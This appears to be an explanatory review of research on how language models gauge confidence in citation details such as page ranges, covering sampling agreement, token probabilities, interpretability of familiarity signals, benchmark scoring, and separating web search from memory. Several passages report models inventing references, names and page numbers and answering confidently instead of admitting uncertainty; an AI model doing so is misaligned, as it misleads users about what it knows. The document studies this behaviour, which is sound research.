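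Some questions in that study didn't include enough information to identify their subject. The models often answered anyway, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption. A question about a page number that doesn't name the edition has the same flaw, so a model that answers it confidently may have assumed an edition without saying so.

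Token probabilities can show uncertainty that is not visible in a model's wording. A model with no information about where a paper starts in a volume of 1,700 articles might give each start page a probability of about 1 in 1,700, but the page it writes will look as definite as one it has memorized.

As with exact sentences, the probability of a whole page number is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives 945 a probability of 40% and then gives 9 a probability of 50%, its probability for 9459 is 20%. Ellinger and Groh instead averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities, which corresponds to 45% in this example. That average is suitable for ranking answers, but it is not the chance that an answer is right.

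To measure confidence in the page range alone, the tester should supply the correct values for the earlier fields in the citation, because a wrong journal or year also affects the numbers that follow it.

Further training can make token probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

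Agreement across repeated answers works even when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities. It also gives a confidence for several levels of detail from the same set of answers. For example, a tester might ask 20 times for the page of a passage in a 300-page book:

| Level | Answers that agree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact page | 4 of 20 give page 203 | 20% |
| Ten-page range | 13 of 20 fall on pages 198–207 | 65% |
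| Chapter | 17 of 20 fall in chapter 8 | 85% |
| Half of the book | 20 of 20 fall in the second half | 100% |

Ellinger and Groh used the same idea to prepare training examples about dates and places. They drew 20 answers to each question and kept the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. For example, if the full dates differed but at least 16 answers gave the same year, they kept the year. If the answers shared no such value, they trained the model to reply "I don't know".

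A model's answers may also agree only because it is giving a default answer. If it gives pages 1–15 for most invented titles, agreement on pages 1–15 for a real paper is very weak evidence that it knows that paper's page numbers.

Blanks are the least precise measure, because a blank shows only that the model's confidence was below some unknown threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With this penalty, an answer scores better than a blank on average exactly when its chance of being right is above *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

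Repeating the test at several thresholds gives a rough measure of confidence in each field. If a model fills in a page range at 50% and leaves it blank at 75%, its confidence presumably lies between the two. If the model follows the instruction, more than 75% of the page ranges it still fills in at the 75% threshold should also be correct. If it leaves out titles and page ranges equally often when the penalty rises, it has become more cautious without distinguishing between them.

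### Asking who wrote a paper that may not exist

In an early test, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used agreement to detect invented references without looking anything up. They considered these references a convenient case for studying the wider problem of hallucination, because a title search usually shows whether a paper exists.

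They picked 200 computer science topics at random from a standard list and asked six models for five titles on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for it in quotation marks found it. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and Llama 2 70B 66.2%.

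The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. For the direct method, they asked whether the paper existed, using three wordings and taking ten answers to each, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect method, they asked who wrote the paper, three times in separate conversations, and then had the same model estimate how much the author lists overlapped.

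The indirect question follows the advice that detectives should interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses can easily both say "yes" to a false story, but they are unlikely to invent the same details. In one example, a model confirmed that a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but the lists of authors it gave had no names in common. One list consisted of Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, who wrote a real textbook with almost the same title.

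For GPT-4, the two methods worked about equally well. The indirect question separated real from invented titles with an AUROC of 0.878, and the best direct question reached 0.887. Asking for authors worked better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining the methods worked best for every model. Neither method worked well for the smaller Llama models or GPT-3.

The method fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error occurs when a model knows a real title but not its authors, because the names it gives then vary and the paper looks invented.

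Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in some sense "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that part of the problem may lie in how it generates text. The models they tested are old, so their rates of invention are weak evidence about current ones. The method can still be reused, and the researchers suggest extending it to years and venues. They warn that a paper can appear as a preprint, at a workshop and in a journal, each with a different year.

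Page ranges raise the same problem with versions, but they are harder to guess from a title. A title about exploratory data analysis suggests John Tukey as the author, while hardly any title suggests page 9459. Page ranges can also be checked separately from authorship. A model might name the same authors for the Lewis paper every time but give a different page range, which would show that it has learned of the paper but not its page range.

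### Knowing when to stop

A model can also go wrong by listing more than it has learned. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether models could recall everything they had learned about a person and then stop.

The researchers generated diaries for invented people. Each diary had one to eight entries, and each entry had one to eight details, such as the time of day. They trained the models on every entry as a separate document. They also trained the models to list all of a person's entries for 90% of the people, then tested them on people from the remaining 10%. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, without errors or additions.

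The researchers trained three families of open models, with between 7 million and 3 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 64,000 diaries. With enough parameters and diaries, models from all three families learned to list the right number of entries, though the size they needed varied. After training on 32,000 diaries, an OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for a Pythia model with 70 million and 13% for the smallest Flan-T5 model.

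Prato and colleagues attribute most of the failures to models recalling the wrong number of entries rather than getting their content wrong. The weaker models stopped too early or invented extra entries, apparently at random. Longer diaries were no harder than shorter ones, at least up to eight entries. All the models did better when the researchers combined each person's entries into one document, and the Flan-T5 models became almost perfect.

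This is good evidence that a model can learn where its knowledge of a narrow topic ends, but weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots can, because these models were trained on thousands of examples of the task. The entries were also numbered, so a model might have stopped when it could not find the next one. The study did not measure confidence in individual details.

Chapter titles allow a similar test. The tester can ask the model to list the chapters of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without mentioning that there are twelve, and check whether it stops after "Alice's Evidence" or invents a thirteenth. A contents list usually appears in a single document, which was the easier condition in the diary study. A complete list of an author's papers should be harder because it is spread across many documents.

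### How familiarity can suppress "I don't know"

A model may make confident errors because it recognises the subject of a question and treats this as a sign that it can answer. Ferrando and colleagues found signals of this recognition using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate signals that people can often interpret. They studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

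The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories.

They then changed the signals to see whether this affected the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller Gemma 2 chat model decline nearly every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the signal made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" signal had a smaller overall effect but led the model to invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The results for the larger Gemma model and Llama were similar but weaker.

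Two correct facts were enough for a name to count as known, so a paper would qualify if the model could give only its first author and year.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Signals that the model can't answer are active by default, and recognising a name weakens them. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers strengthened the signals for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

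The mechanism can also go wrong without interference. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked about Josh Batson, who is less famous, it declined. Some of the signals for a known name were weakly active for Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed these signals strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

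These interventions are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but the explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the signals for an unknown name did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the signals' normal activity. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and neither group tested page numbers.

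Familiarity could explain why GPT-4.1 mini left most DOIs of obscure publications blank while GPT-4.1 guessed the pages of the famous Lewis paper. But the models, fields and prompts also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence that familiarity matters.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal that may be more useful for single fields. They measured it after the model had read the whole question, so it could in principle differ between a question about a paper's author and one about its page range. Among questions that an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model chose to answer, the signal separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about things that were undisclosed or under investigation.

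Familiarity might also affect how models judge their own abilities. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale asked four models for science and technology problems they were sure they could solve, then changed the terms, numbers and language of the instructions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 judged that they could not solve 79% of the altered problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same of 46%. Kale concludes that memorised solutions had inflated the models' confidence. That is plausible, but the models may also have been reacting to the translation or the unfamiliar terms, and solving a problem differs from recalling a page number.

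### Why tests discourage blanks

Even a model that can accurately judge how likely its answers are to be right may have learned not to express doubt, because most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, even guessing a start page from 1,700 possibilities has a higher expected score than leaving the answer blank.

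The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of any model's behaviour results from the scoring. It also suggests that adding one honesty test won't change much if developers still compare models mainly by the number of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the established benchmarks to state a confidence threshold and penalise errors.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) penalises wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

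hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer fully correctly, not among all its answers. The firm published the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the other three rates below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

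| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The leading models clearly differ in how readily they guess, but a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows more. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a main score of 43. Together, these two figures imply that it answered about 24% of all questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 73%.

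The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right has a hallucination rate of 100%, even if it correctly states 90% confidence in its answers. But changes in the rate can show whether a new model has learned more or learned to abstain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that drop must have come from the newer model declining questions that the older one would have answered wrongly.

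AA-Omniscience doesn't measure levels of detail, so its overall rate can't show whether a model abstains more often on precise details than on general ones. For references, a tester could calculate the same rate separately for titles, years and page ranges.

### Measuring the fall in confidence

No published work seems to measure how a model's confidence changes from a title to a page range, or from a chapter to a page. The closest recent evidence comes from Ellinger and Groh, who trained models to adapt their level of detail. They compared each trained model's answers with the original model's to check whether the answers became less specific more often where the original had low token probabilities.

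Low confidence made less specific answers more likely for all four models on all three sets of questions, including on topics the training had not covered. The size of the effect varied widely. On one set, low confidence multiplied the odds of a less specific answer from Qwen3.5-9B by about 11, while on another it multiplied the odds for the small model LFM2.5-1.2B by 1.3. Specificity is also hard to judge. Two human raters initially agreed on only 68% of 200 sampled pairs.

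The experiment shows that models can learn to give less detail when they are less confident, but not that they do so without this training. Ellinger and Groh also cite a 2026 argument by Yona and colleagues that factual accuracy has improved mainly because models know more, and less because they are better at recognizing what they don't know.

To measure the fall directly, a tester can compare the drop in confidence between two fields with the drop in accuracy. These three invented models are equally accurate:

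| Model | Titles correct | Confidence in titles | Page ranges correct | Confidence in page ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 35% | 35% |
| B | 95% | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| C | 95% | 65% | 35% | 65% |

Accuracy is 60 points lower for page ranges than for titles in all three models. Confidence falls by 60 points for model A, 15 for model B and none for model C. Model B's confidence reflects some of the added uncertainty, but it falls only a quarter as far as it should. The tester should use the same works for both fields, because otherwise the gap could come from the choice of works.

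The same test can check whether familiarity inflates the model's confidence. Among papers whose page ranges the model gets wrong, the tester can compare its confidence for highly cited and little-cited ones. If it does, the wrong page ranges for famous papers should come with higher percentages and fewer blanks. But the model may also partly remember a famous paper's true range, which would justify somewhat higher confidence.

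Preprints that received their journal page numbers only after the training cutoff avoid this complication. A tester can compare the model's confidence in the page ranges it gives for these preprints with its confidence in those it gives for invented titles in the same journal. If the model is 60% confident about the real preprints and 10% confident about the invented titles, the extra 50 points can't come from memory of the page numbers.

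## Keeping search apart from memory

The tests described so far are closed-book, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer. A model with search may have remembered a correct page range, copied it from a web page, or remembered it only after a search result supplied the right volume. A wrong range may come from poor memory, a faulty web page or a copying mistake. We can't tell which from the answer alone, so the model's score reflects both its memory and its use of search.

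### A test of 931 papers with search on

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a large test of this kind on 931 papers from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Of these, 393 were popular papers from 2010 to 2022, 347 were among the least-cited quarter in their venue, and 191 dated from 2025 or 2026. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author and asked for the reference in BibTeX, a text format that lists each field separately. Each model could use its own company's web search.

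The answer key accepted any real version of a paper, whether preprint, proceedings or journal article. This is fair to a model that cites the preprint, but a record with the preprint's year and the journal's page numbers would also count as correct, because the researchers checked each field separately against every version.

They gave every field one of five labels, leaving out fields that didn't apply to the paper:

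| Label | Meaning | Share of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | matches a real version of the paper | 83.6% |
| Missing | the model left the field out | 10.1% |
| Partial | overlaps with the right value, like a shortened author list | 3.5% |
| Fabricated | has no apparent source | 1.8% |
| Substituted | comes from a different paper or the wrong version | 1.0% |

A program identified the correct and missing values, which made up 93.6% of the fields. A language model sorted the rest, and a person who relabelled a sample agreed with it 80% of the time. The distinction between fabricated and substituted values is least reliable for numbers, because the model compared each value with the answer key and did not search for its source.

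The difficulty appears in one of the paper's examples, where Gemini gave pages 539–547 for a well-known NeurIPS paper on social networks. The key lists pages 548–556. Rao and Callison-Burch call Gemini's range fabricated and suggest that the model remembered the paper's length but not its position. But the wrong range ends on the page before the right one begins. It could belong to the preceding paper, which would make it a substituted value, or another database might number the volume differently. Because search was on, Gemini might also have copied the range from a search result.

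### Wrong papers and wrong fields

Although 83.6% of fields were correct, only 50.9% of records were correct in every field. Each record had about eight applicable fields, so if errors fell at random, about 23% of records would be perfect. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some of the records.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of error. Sometimes the model gives the record of a different paper, so many fields are wrong together. Other times it has the right paper but gets a single field wrong, such as the page range. They infer the first pattern from how often errors coincide; for example, when the year was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 91% of the time.

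However, few records described an entirely different paper. Of the 1,372 records with an error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and 14 had three or more substituted values. Missing values probably explain much of the clustering of errors, since they were ten times as common as substituted values and a blank record is wrong in every field.

The true number of wrong papers is probably somewhat higher than 14. In one case, GPT-5 gave a different paper by the same first author, from the same year and on the same disease. The judge labelled its title, journal and DOI as substituted, but its volume, issue and pages as fabricated, although they fitted the journal GPT-5 had named. A similar record with one fewer recognisable value would have missed the threshold. The researchers recommend checking the author, venue and year to catch such cases, but in this one only the venue would have revealed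 the error.

### Page numbers and authors

Page numbers suffered most when papers were unfamiliar. The table shows the share of correct values for all three models together.

| Field | Popular | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| All authors' surnames | 87.4% | 77.0% | 68.2% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

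Accuracy was lower for recent papers than for popular ones, by 52 percentage points for page numbers and 18 for first authors. The prompt included the first author's name, so the full author list is a fairer comparison. Accuracy for the full list was 19 points lower, still a much smaller drop than for page numbers.

The models got a surname wrong for a fifth of the recent papers, which is odd because the prompt included it. Some of those records were presumably blank or described another paper, so they would also lack the correct page numbers. Part of the fall in page accuracy therefore comes from failing to find the paper.

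For popular papers, page ranges were correct more often than full author lists, whereas in closed-book tests page numbers are among the weakest fields. Copying from web pages would explain the difference well. But these models are also newer than those in the closed-book tests, and some of the errors in author lists were only differences in how names were written.

### Do the models lean on memory?

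Rao and Callison-Burch argue that accuracy would be the same for all three groups of papers if search made up for gaps in memory. Accuracy instead fell from 92.7% of fields for popular papers to 65.0% for recent ones, so they conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because popular papers are also easier to find. Thousands of web pages repeat their details, while a paper from last month may appear only on a publisher's site that the search engine hasn't indexed yet. The models searched for 97.4% of the records, so search could have produced much of the difference.

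The study's own results support this alternative. On AI papers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for those dated 2025 to 34.6% for those dated 2026, although both years fall after its stated cutoff of October 2024. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this drop to search engines indexing new papers late. GPT-5 may have learned some of the 2025 papers as preprints, and the two years together include only 49 papers. Still, the 25-point drop is not much smaller than GPT-5's full 35-point drop between popular and recent papers.

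Gemini 3 Flash could not have memorised many of the recent papers either, since its stated cutoff is January 2025. Yet it got 83.4% of their fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the latest cutoff of the three. The gap more likely comes from differences in how well the companies' search tools work than from differences in memory.

GPT-5 also answered 49 times without searching and got 85.1% of the fields in those answers right. This score is a poor measure of its memory because GPT-5 chose which papers to look up, and 48 of the 49 it didn't look up were popular. On the popular papers it did look up, it got about 93% right. When Gemini and Claude didn't search, they produced no usable record, so their score of 0% doesn't measure what they remember.

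Rao and Callison-Burch also describe models that find the right paper and then rebuild its record from memory. This may well happen, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a field or produced it from memory.

Other kinds of questions provide better evidence that models lean on memory when they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning, not its search results. The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer from the searchable collection. On average, models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, compared with 26.1% without search. The models had evidently dropped answers they could have given from memory, so a score with search can also understate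 what a model remembers.

### Testing with search switched off

The simplest way to separate memory from search is to ask the same questions with and without it. The tester should compare the answers work by work:

| Without search | With search | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | the model remembers the value, but may have copied it when it searched |
| wrong | right | search supplied the value or helped the model recall it |
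| right | wrong | search led the model away from a correct memory |
| wrong | wrong | neither memory nor search produced the value |

Each condition needs several answers per work.

The overall difference between a model's scores with and without search measures the value of one particular search system. In *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered 21.5% of questions about recent news without search, 74% with the researchers' search tools and 90% with OpenAI's own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' tools but only 40% with Anthropic's. Some correct answers without search were guesses rather than memories. Several models correctly guessed that the CIA had carried out a strike in Venezuela, based on the agency's history of covert operations.

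Leaving search on and keeping only the answers a model gives without searching is a poor shortcut. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, found that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of questions about new events but only 1% of textbook questions. The unsearched answers are therefore mostly ones the model had high confidence in. Both models were also worse at choosing when to search if a question had no cue such as a year or the word "recent".

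The tester also has to confirm that search was off. In the same study, the program meant to detect searches by Gemini 2.5 Flash counted every response as a search. Using a version of the model without search access is safer than relying on a search indicator or an instruction not to search.

### Reading the search log

When search has to stay on, a log of what the model retrieved can narrow down the source of an answer. If a correct page range appears nowhere in the retrieved text, the model must have remembered it or worked it out. If the range does appear, the model may have copied it or known it already.

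The log should record which pages the model opened as well as its searches. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about facts that had changed after their training. When GPT-5.6 Luna used its normal web search, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases and answered from snippets, the short extracts in a list of results. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after someone else had taken over, and cited an outdated article on the company's site.

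Search snippets may partly explain why models do so badly on page numbers for recent papers. A snippet often shows the title and authors but probably rarely the page range, so a model that reads no further has to remember the range, guess it or leave it out.

To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues also saved ten search results for each question and gave every model the same set. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. That difference could come from the questions, but a further experiment suggests that it depends partly on whether the model finds the right page. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page among the results. It accepted none when the researchers put the same page in the prompt.

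The same approach could settle the question about memory that Rao and Callison-Burch raise. A tester could put the publisher's page for each paper into the prompt and ask for the record. If the gap between popular and recent papers disappeared, the likely cause would be difficulty finding the papers. Memory would be the more likely explanation if much of the gap remained.

Saved pages also let the tester detect copying directly, by changing the page range on a saved page to that of another article in the same volume. A model that gives the altered range has copied it, while one that gives the true range has almost certainly remembered it. The model must have no access to the live web, where it could find the true range, and the tester should keep the altered pages off the web.

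### Using works newer than the cutoff

For works published after the training cutoff, a correct page range must come from search or luck. But stated cutoffs are uncertain, and a model may also have gaps in what it learned about earlier periods. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in their scores. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse for events after February 2023, almost two years before its stated cutoff, and collapsed after December 2024. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff is July 2024. Asking the model doesn't help either, as GPT-OSS-120B gave its own cutoff as September 2021.

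A model may therefore know little about papers from the last year or two before its cutoff. If a tester counts them all as "known", the comparison with newer papers will understate how much memory contributes.

Publishing the test also means that models may find its questions and answers online, a problem that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) discusses. Real page ranges are already public, but invented titles stop working as controls once a model can find a web page that lists them as fakes.

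### When the detail matters more than the measurement

Someone who needs a correct reference can let the model find the paper and have a program copy the record from a database, without having to know whether the model remembered it. Szeider (2026) tested this in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* with 104 computer science papers, using vague descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in three setups: with web search alone, with access to dblp but writing the record itself, and with a tool that exported the record from dblp straight to a file. The table gives averages over three runs.

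| Result | Web search | dblp, model writes the record | dblp, direct export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, faulty record | 23.1% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Access to dblp raised the share of papers the model identified correctly from 51% to 84%. But among the correctly identified papers, the share with a perfect record hardly changed, at 55% with web search and 56% when the model wrote the record from dblp. The model often left out the DOI, volume or pages even when it had access to the database, and only direct export fixed this.

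With web search, 6.7% of the records contained wrong values. Szeider found that the model changed unfamiliar names to more common ones, such as Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad, and invented page numbers when it couldn't find them. Such errors are hard to spot because they look more normal than the correct values.

The answer key also came from dblp, so a directly exported record was certain to match it once the model had picked the right paper. The experiment shows that direct export prevents copying errors, but it doesn't test whether dblp's records are correct. Direct export also doesn't help the model identify the right paper from a vague request, and about 16% of the exported records still belonged to the wrong paper. A user could reduce that share by choosing among the candidates.

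Rao and Callison-Burch tried a related method with clibib, a program that fetches records from bibliographic databases. They gave each model its earlier record and the fetched one and asked it to correct the differences. The share of fully correct records rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When the models instead called clibib during their search, that figure was 4.8%. The separate correction step had an advantage, however, because its lookup started from the paper's known web address or DOI, which the models had to find themselves when they called clibib during the search.

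For a single paper, the following steps need no special software beyond a way to request the record:

1. Use the model or a search engine to find the paper's DOI, and open the link to confirm that it leads to the right paper. PyPI's *clibib* page warns that searching by title can return incomplete or incorrect matches.
2. Request the record by DOI. Crossref's *Content negotiation* explains how to get it in BibTeX from the DOI's own web address.
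3. Paste the record into the reference list without letting a model retype it.
4. Compare the page range with the first and last pages of the published PDF.

The last step is necessary because databases contain errors too. Crossref's *About the Metadata quality improvements category* says that publishers supply the records and sometimes make mistakes, including in page numbers. Other problems arise because many journals have replaced page numbers with article numbers. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found that OpenAlex often lists the internal page numbers of these articles, which start from 1 and so can't identify an article within a volume. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) traces many misdirected citations to the same change. Five of the ten most-cited articles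 in *Nature Communications* have the article number 1, and they apparently rank so high because they receive citations meant for other articles.

Some records have no page number. *Beyond openness* (2025) found a first page in only 35% of OpenAlex's records of Chinese journal articles. Two databases can also give different years for the same paper, and both can be right. According to *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025), OpenAlex tends to give the year a paper first appeared, while Web of Science more often gives the year of the journal issue. A tester who builds an answer key from one database will therefore mark some correct answers wrong.

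*CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026 both checked references automatically and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers. Such checks can catch an invented paper or a wrong volume, but database records don't show where a quotation appears in a book, so the writer has to look it up in the edition they are citing.
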